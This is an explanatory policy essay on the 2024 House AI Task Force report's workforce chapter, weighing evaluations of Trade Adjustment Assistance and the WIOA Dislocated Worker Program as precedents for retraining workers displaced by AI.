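# The 2024 House AI Task Force report and earlier retraining programs as a model for AI

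## What the report says and which precedents it cites

In December 2024 a bipartisan task force of the US House of Representatives published a report on artificial intelligence. One of its fifteen chapters, on pages 87 to 110, deals with education and the workforce. In that chapter the task force lists federal programs, some of them decades old, that Congress might evaluate, expand or update as AI changes work. It names no past technological transition, such as the mechanization of farms or the arrival of computers in offices, though readers often credit the chapter with drawing lessons from such transitions.

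Those programs are the closest thing to a precedent in the chapter. Several serve displaced workers (called "dislocated workers" in US law), who lose their jobs because the work has disappeared, not because they quit or were fired for misconduct. Whether the programs are a good model for AI depends in large part on whether they helped the people they were meant for. Some of the evidence on this comes from random assignment, in which a lottery decides who is offered a place so that researchers can attribute later differences to the program.

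### The task force

Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries, a Democrat, created the task force in February 2024 and appointed 24 members, twelve from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as co-chair. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) describes the report as a starting point for AI policy in the Congress that took office in January 2025. The task force's work ended when it delivered the report, which is not binding. By the task force's count, the report contains 66 key findings and 89 recommendations that legislators can choose from.

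The task force members heard from a panel of four experts on the workforce, including Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and Simon Johnson, an economist at MIT. *Power and Progress* (2023), which Johnson wrote with Daron Acemoglu, covers a thousand years of new technology and argues that workers shared in the gains only when institutions and bargaining power favored sharing them. The task force therefore had access to this history, but its report includes very little of it.

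### Five findings and twelve recommendations

The chapter has five key findings. Employers and employees increasingly use AI at work. The country needs much better basic teaching in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) to develop its own AI talent. A more skilled technical workforce would strengthen American leadership in AI. Adopting AI requires AI literacy, which the task force defines as understanding how AI works and using it responsibly and effectively. Schoolteachers need resources to promote that literacy.

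All five reflect concern about a shortage of skills, and none is about losing a job. The background evidence also suggests a shortage. Kudrin and colleagues highlight that American pupils do poorly in math and science compared with pupils in other rich countries, and that national math scores fell during the pandemic to about their level of twenty years earlier.

The twelve recommendations sort into four aims.

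| Aim | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Train more people for AI jobs | Invest in STEM and AI education in schools; provide the resources people need to build AI skills; form public-private partnerships; develop regional expertise through partnerships of government, universities and industry; broaden the pathways into AI work; support curricula from the National Science Foundation |
| Count and define AI jobs | Build a full picture of the AI workforce; standardize job categories, tasks and skills |
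| Spread AI literacy | Promote it across the country; give educators training and resources |
| Look after people already in the labor market | Evaluate existing workforce development programs; monitor how labor laws and worker protections bear on AI |

Half of the chapter's twelve items concern the supply of people who will build or run AI systems. Only one deals directly with retraining people whose jobs have disappeared, and it calls for Congress to evaluate existing workforce programs.

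The report describes apprenticeships and community colleges in its background text but gives neither a recommendation of its own, even though both fit the task force's diagnosis. Employers have left AI-related jobs unfilled partly because they look for four-year technical degrees, which are scarce, and Kudrin and colleagues expect Congress to encourage the hiring of people without one. Registered apprenticeships, which combine paid work with instruction under standards approved by the Labor Department or a state, are an obvious way to do that, as are two-year colleges. But because the report only describes apprenticeship, it would be inaccurate to cite it as an endorsement of apprenticeship for the age of AI.

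### What stands in for history

The chapter's only general statement about the past is that jobs have been automated for centuries. This is true, but it leaves open how the weavers, farmhands or switchboard operators fared, how long they took to recover, and whether any public program made a difference. A legislator could read it as reassurance that we have been through this before or as a warning that it went badly for many of those displaced, and the chapter doesn't indicate which reading is right.

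The list of programs is more concrete. It has four main entries, which differ a good deal in what they do:

- The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA) is the main federal law on job training. Its Dislocated Worker Program pays for job-search help and training whatever the cause of the layoff, so a worker displaced by AI could already apply.
- Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) began in 1962 and gave training and income support to workers displaced by imports. Its authority to certify new groups of workers had lapsed in July 2022, more than two years before the task force cited it.
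- Unemployment insurance replaces part of a lost wage for a limited time. It is income support, and it teaches nobody a new trade.
- Work-based learning covers arrangements in which people learn on the job, apprenticeships among them.

TAA comes closest to a true historical parallel, because Congress designed it around one identifiable economic shock. That shock was trade, though, so a reader has to supply the argument that losing a job to a foreign factory resembles losing it to software. In both cases the old job is unlikely to return, and the worker's skills may have lost value everywhere at once. But import competition hit particular factories and towns, which made the victims fairly easy to identify, while AI may cut jobs in one occupation across thousands of employers.

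The task force's list starts with the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), but it could have started with the Manpower Development and Training Act, a closer precedent for AI. Congress passed that act in 1962, the year Trade Adjustment Assistance began, largely out of concern for workers displaced by automation. WIOA descends from it through three later laws.

The chapter's remaining comparison is between AI literacy and digital literacy, the everyday competence with computers and the internet that schools and libraries have taught for a generation. This modest parallel with an earlier technology is relevant to how people learn to use a tool, but is of little help to workers whose employers no longer need them.

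The report's other chapters might have filled this gap, especially the one on agriculture, since farming is the standard example of labor-saving technology. Around 40 percent of American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent are now. Kudrin and colleagues, who summarize every chapter, write that the agriculture chapter predicts AI will "further mechanize agriculture", a phrase that acknowledges earlier machines. By their account, the chapter also covers yields, water, wildfire, and how cost, technical skill and rural connectivity slow adoption. The small business chapter covers AI literacy, startup costs and the burden of compliance, and the finance chapter notes that banks have long used AI. None of these summaries mentions an earlier wave of displaced workers. A summary can leave out a passing remark, so this is weaker evidence than the text of the workforce chapter, but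 it is unlikely to omit a detailed historical comparison.

### A test of novelty that nobody applied to job loss

The task force had a way to decide when the past is a good guide. The report opens with seven principles, and one is that policymakers should ask how new an AI issue is. The issue may be new because AI can do something that nothing could do before, it may be an older issue that AI has changed significantly, or it may be an old issue that AI leaves much as it was. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, praised this principle specifically in the collection by Iyer and Hendrix (2024), *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, quoting the phrase "truly new for AI due to capabilities that did not previously exist".

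Each answer implies a different policy. If AI displaces workers much as imports or earlier machines did, existing programs are the right tools, and the only questions are whether they work and have enough money. If AI has changed the problem, by displacing workers faster or by reaching office workers with degrees, the programs need new eligibility rules and new courses. If the problem is new, for instance because AI also becomes able to do the jobs that people retrain for, retraining may be the wrong policy.

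The workforce chapter never applies this test to job loss. The task force lists existing programs for Congress to evaluate, expand or update, which implicitly assumes one of the two milder answers. That assumption may be right, but the whole case for using the old programs as a model depends on it.

The task force expects generative AI to augment most jobs rather than replace them, and it estimates that about 40 percent of the workforce will need new skills within three years. These forecasts are based on surveys of employers. A 2023 IBM survey, which asked executives how much of their own workforce would have to retrain, reported the same percentage over the same period.

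The employer surveys are useful because employers know things about their plans that nobody else does, but the surveys are poor evidence on displacement. Executives have little to gain from telling a pollster about future layoffs. Describing jobs as "augmented" can also hide the loss of workers who did the same job. If AI lets four accountants do the work of five, all four remaining jobs are augmented, but one accountant is out of work.

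The programs the task force lists are also mostly a poor match for the need it predicts. If AI mostly changes jobs that people keep, workers will need upskilling, meaning training for a changed version of their present job. TAA and the Dislocated Worker Program exist mainly for reskilling, which is training for a different job after the old one has gone. WIOA lets local boards spend only a limited share of their money on people who are still employed.

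Two years later, the forecast has held up reasonably well in the aggregate. SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the December 2026 report of a private task force, finds that AI has not caused mass unemployment and may be changing the tasks within jobs before it changes the number of jobs. It also finds that entry-level hiring has stalled in some fields, for disputed reasons, and cautions that low unemployment can coexist with concentrated disruption. Retraining programs exist for concentrated disruption, so low national unemployment does not show that they will go unused.

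### How people received it

Reactions in December 2024 divided mostly over regulation. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Iyer and Hendrix that the report touched on many harms, including "worker dislocation", but offered few meaningful policies to address them. The tally of recommendations supports her criticism, at least for the workforce chapter. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the report a practical blueprint and liked that it avoided "sweeping mandates or untested ideas". That description is fair to the retraining programs, which evaluators have tested with uneven results. The chapter would have been stronger if it had reported those results.

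In a statement titled *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed findings that matched the Chamber's call for rules set sector by sector according to risk.

Civil rights lawyers, consumer and children's advocates, and free-market think tanks also sent comments to Iyer and Hendrix. None of them discussed WIOA, TAA or whether federal retraining has worked. The historical precedent they did cite was social media. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress and Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media both recalled how little government did as it spread. That precedent has to do with regulating a technology, not with helping displaced workers. Fazlullah came closest to discussing retraining when she faulted the task force for overlooking the Digital Equity Act, an existing program that could have brought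 AI literacy to people of all ages.

The longer analysis by Kudrin and colleagues does not evaluate the retraining programs either, and it seems that no critic has published an assessment of them as the chapter's precedents. This is understandable in a week when most of the attention was on copyright and the preemption of state law.

### Others who do invoke the past

Other organizations have been readier to cite history in support of their views. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, places AI among earlier technologies going back to the steam engine. Naming a specific case lets readers check the comparison, and steam is not an especially reassuring precedent, because economic historians still debate how many decades British wages lagged behind output.

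In a report on the gap between technologists' and economists' forecasts, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) proposes vocational schooling and tax-advantaged accounts for lifelong learning, but calls such measures incremental. It argues that major economic transitions have historically "required bold policy interventions such as the GI Bill", the 1944 law that paid for veterans' education, or the programs of the New Deal. If that is right, a list of existing programs to evaluate falls well short. But the GI Bill responded to demobilization and the New Deal to the Depression, not to new machines, so they are better evidence that Congress can act on a large scale than of what automation requires.

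The fullest contrast is with the private task force whose findings appeared above. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, launched it with NVIDIA in October 2025. The two task forces are easy to confuse because SCSP's *Bipartisan Task Force Releases Final Report on AI* (2026) uses nearly the same name as the House body. The SCSP task force is not part of Congress, and NVIDIA, one of its two sponsors, sells chips that AI runs on.

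SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report*, published in May 2026, says that the United States "has met technological transitions before" but that this one is different. According to CALO News in *How AI Is Shaping the Future of Work*, the task force members distinguished AI from most earlier general-purpose technologies (those that spread through nearly every industry, as electricity did) because it extends into some kinds of cognitive work, a judgment the House chapter leaves out. This difference makes past success with machines that mostly replaced physical or routine work a less certain guide to machines that draft and analyze.

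The final report followed on December 2, 2026. Like the House chapter, its ten principal findings appeal to history only in general terms, without naming an earlier transition. Its 19 recommendations go further on policy, and SCSP wants them designed or implemented, ideally within 12 to 24 months. It starts by recommending a partnership led by the Labor Department to track AI adoption, hiring and displacement continuously, whereas the House task force had asked for a fuller picture of the AI workforce.

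Policymakers would set measurable labor-market thresholds in advance, and when the data crossed one, support for workers would start or expand in proportion to the need. This would avoid waiting for Congress, which may take years to expand existing programs after layoffs begin. But someone would have to choose the thresholds, and a national unemployment rate would miss trouble confined to one occupation. TAA's trigger was much more local. Before anyone in a particular group of workers could get help, the Labor Department had to find that trade had contributed to the group's job losses.

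## Trade Adjustment Assistance, 1962 to 2022

To receive Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers needed a petition filed with the Labor Department within a year of their layoff. Three or more workers from one workplace could file it, and so could their employer, their union or a state job center. Workers filed 38 percent of the petitions from 1974 to 2016 and employers filed 36 percent, according to *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018).

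Investigators in Washington then had to decide whether trade was responsible for the job losses. They could subpoena company records, and they looked for sales lost to imports, production moved abroad or, from 2002, harm to a company whose supplier or customer had been affected in either of those ways. Workers could qualify if foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job losses, even if it was not the sole cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023).

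A certification covered everyone laid off from the plant over a period of roughly three years, including people who had never heard of the petition. The state got their names from the employer, wrote to them and checked each person's eligibility. Those who qualified had several benefits to choose from:

- The program paid for up to two years of training, or longer for people who needed remedial classes. Most took vocational courses, and fewer than 1 percent trained on the job.
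- Income support gave them something to live on while they studied. Unemployment insurance usually runs out after 26 weeks, long before a two-year course ends, so TAA went on paying the same weekly amount to workers who stayed in training, for up to 130 weeks in all.
- Wage insurance, which Congress added in 2002, was for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It covered half the gap between the old wage and the new one for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000.
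- A tax credit covered most of the cost of health insurance, and small allowances helped with moving or looking for work elsewhere.

By Hyman's figures, income support cost a median of about $15,000 a year per recipient, about twice the $7,500 for training. Workers had to train to receive this allowance, but states could waive the requirement. D'Amico and Schochet (2012), in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program*, report that more than 90 percent of participants in the mid-2000s drew the allowance, but only about half took training that TAA paid for.

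### Sixty years of starts and stops

Trade Adjustment Assistance began as a 1954 proposal by David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers, to aid workers who lost their jobs to imports. A presidential commission he sat on rejected the proposal 16 to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator and again as president, and Congress enacted it in 1962 as part of a bargain for lower tariffs.

Trade Adjustment Assistance received 26 applications in its first six-plus years and approved none, according to Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a history by the former White House budget official Jacob Leibenluft. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the tariff commission interpreted this requirement even more strictly than Congress had written it. The first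 approvals came in November 1969.

Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974 and required decisions within 60 days. The Labor Department certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980 alone. The Reagan administration tried to end the program, and Congress cut the allowances in 1981. According to the Cato Institute, Congress also tightened the test that year, so that imports had to be at least as important as any other cause. The approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in 1981 and 1982. Applications fell too, and one expert suspected that many workers thought the program no longer existed.

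Congress made the largest later expansion in 2009, when it admitted service workers for the first time and lengthened income support for people in training. With the Great Recession adding to the layoffs, the department certified about 280,000 workers in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980. Under the expiry terms of the 2015 renewal, service workers lost their eligibility in July 2021, and the department had to stop certifying anyone a year later. The House twice passed bills that would have extended the program through fiscal 2028, but neither extension became law. People already receiving benefits could continue, and *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024), a fact sheet, reports 6,886 participants in fiscal 2023.

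The House task force used figures from before the lapse. In fiscal 2019, the program received $582.1 million for 28,751 participants, or about $20,200 each. This average is rough because states could spend a year's training money over three years, and because it combines people on long courses with people who only saw a counselor. The task force cited no evaluations of whether the money helped, although economists had been producing them for more than forty years.

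### Comparing participants with other jobless workers

No evaluator has tested TAA by random assignment. The program was an entitlement, so the Labor Department could not turn away eligible workers for an experiment. Evaluators instead compared participants with other unemployed people, which can mislead in either direction. Workers displaced by trade tended to be older and less educated than other job seekers, and many had spent years in relatively well-paid jobs that were disappearing. They would probably have struggled more than the average claimant with or without help, which makes the program look worse than it was. But people who sign up for a long course may be unusually determined, which would make it look better.

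Mathematica, a research firm, surveyed workers who began receiving TAA in 1976, compared them with workers who received only unemployment insurance, and concluded in 1981 that TAA did little to reduce recipients' losses. Its later study of recipients in the late 1980s found that the program reached the workers it was meant to help, but that training did not substantially raise their earnings in the first three years after they claimed unemployment benefits.

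Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci found no statistical evidence in 2011 that TAA improved employment for its beneficiaries overall. According to Equitable Growth, training raised recipients' chance of employment by 10 to 12 percentage points and reduced their earnings losses by 8 to 10 points, compared with recipients who did not train. Because this comparison includes only TAA recipients, it isn't affected by differences between trade-displaced workers and other claimants. But recipients largely decided for themselves whether to train, so those who did may have had better prospects anyway.

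Mathematica's 2012 evaluation, conducted with Social Policy Research Associates, was much more thorough. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) used interviews with 2,054 participants and 1,796 comparison workers from 26 states, about four years after they lost their jobs. The comparison workers were manufacturing workers from the same areas who had claimed unemployment insurance at about the same time. The researchers used workers' characteristics to estimate how likely each was to be a participant, then compared participants with comparison workers who had similar estimated probabilities. They could match on age, schooling, past wages, years in the job, union membership and many other characteristics, but not on how many jobs were left in the worker's old industry.

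TAA participants spent an average of 49 weeks in education or training, against 6 for the comparison group, and 51 percent earned a credential, against 21 percent. Yet in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less than the comparison workers. The gap disappeared when the comparison was limited to people who had used up their unemployment benefits, but that comparison is more favorable to TAA because it leaves out workers who found jobs quickly. Of the participants who had trained for an occupation and were employed in the fourth year, 37 percent worked in that occupation.

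D'Amico and Schochet put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, not counting any benefit from making trade agreements easier to pass. Participants bore about half of that cost because they gave up more in wages than they received in benefits. To gain overall, they would have had to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the comparison workers from the fifth year until retirement.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited the evaluation as grounds for letting the program expire, but Heritage gave too little weight to the timing. About half the trainees finished their courses after the Great Recession had begun, while more of the comparison workers had returned to work before the recession. Four years is also a short time to judge a program that keeps many people out of work for the first two.

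### Investigators who differed by chance

With no lottery to rely on, Hyman used differences in investigators' leniency to isolate the effect of approval. The Labor Department assigned petitions mainly to whichever investigators had time, with some regard to their experience of an industry, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others. Two similar groups of workers from the same industry could therefore have quite different chances of approval for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of other petitions they approved, adjusted for industry and experience. He linked the petitions to Census Bureau earnings records for about 300,000 displaced workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia.

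In a conventional comparison, approved workers earned $964 a year less after the training period than workers whose petitions had failed, but when Hyman used only the differences in approval due to leniency, approval raised earnings by $10,256 a year. Workers gave up about $10,000 while they trained, but after ten years they were about $50,000 ahead in total. This total counts years missing from the data as zero earnings, which is probably why it is smaller than the annual figure suggests. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more of the time.

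The annual gain had disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training courses were longer. Hyman attributes the loss to short vocational courses teaching skills that soon became obsolete. From 2001 to 2007, TAA trainees most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. Software can now do much of the work in the first three jobs, so the same problem could be worse for people who retrain because of AI.

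Hyman's design accounts better for hidden differences between workers than the 2012 evaluation did, and he followed workers for longer and through better economic years, all of which favors his more positive result. But his estimate applies to borderline petitions, which a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject. The effect might differ for workers whom trade had clearly displaced. The estimate also covers the whole package of assistance. Hyman attributes the lasting gains to training, partly because they persisted where courses were longer, but he could not directly separate its effect from that of income support.

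The evidence on wage insurance is stronger. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive summarize it in *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. They compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the minimum age to qualify, in a sample of 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from their access to wage insurance.

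Eligibility for the wage subsidy raised the chance of being employed by 8 to 17 percentage points in the first two years. The effect on employment faded to zero after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy. The extra taxes they paid and the unemployment benefits they did not draw covered the whole cost. The younger workers in this comparison could still get TAA's training and income support, so adding an incentive to go straight back to work did better than offering those benefits alone, at least for people around 50. In a much larger program, though, employers might offer lower wages because they knew the government would make up part of the difference.

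The incentive matters because income support can keep people unemployed for longer. D'Amico and Schochet cite a review of earlier research in which each extra week of available unemployment benefits lengthened unemployment by 0.1 to 0.5 weeks. In their own data, the participants who took income support without training did worst. Displaced workers need something to live on during a two-year course, but paying the allowance to people who weren't in training seems to have been a poor use of money.

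TAA did not reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, the program covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

### Commitment, speed and agency

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank that studies inequality, published Leibenluft's history in March 2026 to draw lessons for AI. Among those lessons, he puts commitment first. Congress treated TAA as a bargaining chip in trade deals, so its rules and funding changed with the politics of trade. In the 1980s, states had to apply every year for money to run it and could not keep permanent staff. Leibenluft also wants aid to grow with the number of displaced workers. The 1974 act included a trust fund that would have grown with imports, but it never took effect.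 He suggests that taxes on those who profit most from AI could pay for a modern version.

His second principle is speed, because workers often waited months or years between losing their jobs and getting help. He would set a deadline for approval, presume that people in high-risk occupations are eligible, and start helping them before they are laid off. The 2012 evaluation gives this some support because participants who started training sooner did better, although D'Amico and Schochet warn that the link may not be causal.

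Agency, by which Leibenluft means workers having a say in what happens to them, has the least evidence to support it. TAA participants already chose their own courses, and he concedes that large training vouchers would be risky given the record of for-profit schools. His best example is a fund that the meatpacker Armour & Company and its unions set up in the 1960s for workers displaced by new machinery. The fund's managers changed the mix of retraining and relocation help as they learned what worked.

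### Proving that AI took the job

TAA's design depends on being able to tell why a job disappeared. For trade there was at least physical evidence, since customs officials count the goods that cross a border. Even so, about 80 percent of the workers in Hyman's data were assigned an investigator who approved between 20 and 80 percent of petitions, which he takes as a sign that trade's role was hard to judge in most applicants' industries. His study relied on these differences between investigators, which also meant that, for many workers, aid depended on who handled the petition.

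A layoff would be even harder to attribute to AI than to trade. If an insurer buys software to draft claim letters, loses some customers and cuts a tenth of its clerks, its managers may not know how many of those jobs the software replaced. They may also prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, which sounds better to investors than weak sales, or to avoid mentioning AI if they fear bad publicity. Some people are harmed without being laid off. If firms stop hiring junior staff, as SCSP reports for some fields, the people affected have no former employer to name in a petition.

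The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed that the Labor Department keep a list of occupations affected by automation and certify workers based on the list and some facts about their layoff. This would be much quicker than investigating every employer. But people would argue over which occupations belong on the list, and it would probably lag behind the technology. Some workers who lost their jobs for reasons other than automation would also get help. Leibenluft would accept that error because he thinks TAA's administrators spent too much effort keeping ineligible workers out.

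### Helping everyone, or only some

The simplest answer is to help laid-off workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. Richard Nixon proposed something like this in 1973, when he wanted to phase out TAA and fund better unemployment benefits for everyone. A universal program needs no investigators to determine the cause of a layoff and can start paying the day it happens. It is also fairer. A laid-off programmer and a laid-off cook both have rent to pay, and it would be perverse to give the programmer far more because software caused the layoff.

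Cost is one argument for a targeted program. At TAA's 2019 average cost per participant, serving a million people would cost about $20 billion, so Congress would be tempted to offer everyone much less. Another argument is that some workers need more help than others. A cook whose restaurant closes can look for work in another kitchen, while a translator whose whole occupation is shrinking may have to start again in a new one.

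There is also a political argument for such assistance. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that voters in the 2004 election punished the incumbent party more for job losses due to foreign competition than for other job losses, and that the effect was larger where the government had denied more applications for TAA. Visible help for people whom AI displaces might likewise reduce hostility to the technology. But unions came to call TAA "burial insurance", and workers may see an AI version the same way if it seems to be offered in exchange for letting the layoffs go ahead.

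Leibenluft favors a higher minimum level of support for all displaced workers, with extra help for those who face unusual harm. This seems the better lesson to draw from TAA's record, provided that the extra help depends on the worker's prospects. Officials can measure whether an occupation is shrinking without establishing why, and doing so would identify many of the workers who most need to retrain. The Dislocated Worker Program already provides the universal part, but the Congressional Research Service notes that TAA's benefits were generally more generous than those available to people who had lost their jobs for other reasons.

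## The Dislocated Worker Program and short-term training

The Dislocated Worker Program serves people who lost their jobs when a plant closed or cut much of its staff, and others who were laid off and are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry. These workers don't have to prove why their jobs disappeared. But self-employed people qualify only if general economic conditions put them out of work, so a freelance illustrator whose clients have switched to AI might have to argue that this counts as such a condition.

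A displaced worker starts at an American Job Center, a local office where anyone can use a computer and search job listings. Staff can also test the worker's skills, run workshops and give one-on-one advice. If this doesn't lead to a suitable job, a counselor may approve a training voucher for a course on a state-approved list. *Navigating Public Job Training* (Deming, Gable and colleagues, 2023) explains that workers must use up other grants first and that most vouchers have a maximum value of $5,000 to $10,000.

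The voucher pays for the course but not for living expenses. TAA could support people in training for up to 130 weeks, whereas WIOA offers only modest help with costs such as child care and transport, and few people receive it. Workers whose unemployment insurance is running out therefore have good reason to choose a short course. The median program on the state lists lasts 32 weeks, and a quarter last 12 weeks or less.

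They also have to choose with very little information. Deming and colleagues counted about 75,000 eligible programs from more than 7,000 providers. There were about 220,000 trainees in the 2019 program year, or roughly three per program. The Labor Department opened a website in 2020 to let people compare results, but its first release lacked earnings data for more than 95 percent of programs.

### The task force's figures

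The House task force reports that the Dislocated Worker Program received $1.095 billion in fiscal 2023 and served 212,018 people in program year 2022. That is about $5,200 per person, roughly a quarter of the TAA average. The figure is approximate because program year 2022 began three months before fiscal 2023. It is also a poor guide to what a trainee receives, since most of the money goes to staff and job-search help. Deming and colleagues put the average cost of training across WIOA's programs at $1,854 per trainee in 2019.

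The task force criticizes the program because Congress has never given it as much money as the law authorized, short courses may not prepare people for the jobs that automation creates, and the median earnings linked to listed programs are only $29,388 a year.

The last figure, from Deming and colleagues, is less precise than it looks. They assigned each program the average earnings of WIOA trainees in the occupation it trains for, then found the median program. A program that enrolled nobody through WIOA therefore counts as much as one that enrolled hundreds, and the method assigns the same earnings to good and bad nursing-assistant courses. The trainees also include people from WIOA's Adult program, many of them poor, who probably earned less than displaced workers to begin with.

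The annual figure of $29,388 is an extrapolation from one quarter. Deming and colleagues give median earnings of $7,513 in the third quarter after completion, which would make a slightly higher $30,052 over a year. They compare their result with median earnings of $38,792 for high school graduates, but that benchmark appears to cover only full-time workers, which exaggerates the gap.

Still, the evidence supports the task force's general point. Using individual records, Deming and colleagues estimate that more than 40 percent of trainees earn under $25,000 a year. They also found over 10,000 listed programs that train for occupations the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to shrink. The steepest projected declines are for typists, data entry keyers and legal secretaries, which makes these occupations poor choices for someone who has just lost an office job to software.

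The task force also cites a finding by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that few workers take part in training and that those who do often need it least. The second part of that finding does not fit WIOA very well. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzed about 23 million WIOA records from 2017 to 2023. In those records, 62.5 percent of trainees had low incomes, compared with 20.2 percent of participants who received no training. Trainees were also somewhat less educated. However, they were younger, with a median age of 30 compared with 39, so WIOA training may be missing many of the older workers who have the most trouble finding another job.

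Participation is low, as the OECD finding would suggest. Only about 5 percent of the records that Jacobs and Canedy studied involved training, partly because the records include everyone who got job-search help from the public employment service. Within the Adult and Dislocated Worker programs, about 200,000 of 500,000 participants a year receive vouchers. The Dislocated Worker Program funded roughly 35,000 courses of training a year, less than a quarter of the total in the data.

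### A lottery at the job centers

Unlike TAA, the program has had a random-assignment evaluation. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* covers the Adult and Dislocated Worker programs under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA), which WIOA replaced. The services changed little between the two laws, so the results are still relevant.

The researchers chose 28 local areas at random to represent the country. From November 2011 to April 2013, more than 200 job centers in those areas randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups. One group could use only basic services, such as job listings and computers. A second could also get staff help, mainly one-on-one advice, skills assessments and workshops. The third could get all of these services and apply for funded training. The restrictions lasted 15 months, and people in every group could still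 find training elsewhere.

| Services available | Took any training within 30 months | Average earnings over 30 months, from surveys | Average earnings over 36 months, from employer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic services only | 34% | $36,079 | $44,664 |
| Basic services and staff help | 41% | $43,211 | $47,960 |
| Basic services, staff help and funded training | 50% | $39,528 | $46,509 |

Staff help raised earnings by about $7,100, or 20 percent, according to the surveys, and by about $3,300, or 7 percent, according to employer reports. The help was also cheap, and Mathematica estimated that society gained about $3,000 for each person offered it, even using the smaller earnings figure.

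The smaller figure is easier to believe. People in the second group received an average of only 27 more minutes of individual help than those in the first, and $7,100 would be a very large gain from half an hour of help. Employer reports omit self-employment and informal work, but they don't depend on people's memories or on who answers a survey. The gain in those reports had mostly disappeared by the third year, which suggests that staff help got people into work sooner but didn't permanently raise their pay.

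The result is less certain for displaced workers. In the surveys, staff help raised their earnings by $900 to $1,000 a quarter toward the end of the study, about as much as it did for people in the Adult program. But in the employer reports for the twelfth quarter, displaced workers who were offered staff help earned about $400 less than those who were not, while in the Adult program those offered it earned about $500 more than those who were not. The $400 difference could easily be chance, but the evaluation's most encouraging finding may apply mainly to the Adult program.

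Funded training showed no earnings benefit. People who could apply for it earned less in total than people offered only staff help, by $3,684 in the surveys and $1,451 in the employer reports, though neither difference was statistically significant. Those who could apply were more likely to be in class early on, and so less likely to be working. Their earnings later caught up but did not clearly exceed the other group's.

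Mathematica calls this evidence inconclusive, and the small difference in enrollment explains why. Access to funded training raised the share of people who trained by only 9 percentage points, because half of those with access never trained and many of those without it found another way to pay. If training raised a person's earnings by $2,000 a year, a 9-point increase in training would raise the whole group's average earnings by only $180 a year, far too little for a study of this size to detect. The losses are hard to take literally for the same reason. If the additional trainees accounted for the whole $3,684 difference, they would have lost about $41,000 each over 30 months, nearly as much as the average person in the comparison group earned in that time.

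The experiment shows that adding WIA vouchers to the training people could already get made little difference, not that training is useless. That is the more relevant result for a legislator deciding whether to pay for more vouchers. One likely reason is that the courses were poorly matched to employers' needs. Among people with access to vouchers, only 41 percent of those who trained for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about one in five trainees dropped out of a program.

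Conditions were also unfavorable. Unemployment averaged about 8 percent in 2012, program funding was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money. The people in the study differed from the office workers in many AI forecasts. About 77 percent had no more than a high school education, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years.

### Trainees from AI-exposed jobs

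Benjamin Hyman, whose study of TAA used differences between investigators, has since examined how workers in jobs exposed to AI fare after WIOA training. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares trainees with similar people who sought help at job centers but received only job-search assistance.

An occupation counts as exposed to AI if a machine or language model could do many of its tasks. One of the researchers told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that the most common highly exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. Movers, industrial truck drivers and packagers were among the least exposed. The measure describes what AI could do, so a worker from an exposed occupation did not necessarily lose the job to AI. Much of the data also comes from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

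In the original August 2025 version, trainees from highly exposed jobs gained from training, but about 25 percent less than trainees from less exposed jobs. Among the exposed workers, those who trained for other AI-intensive work gained 29 percent less than those who took more general training, according to the abstract quoted by the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2025). Those who trained for AI-intensive work still did better than similar people who had only job-search help. The paper estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could earn more by moving into work that was more AI-intensive than their old job.

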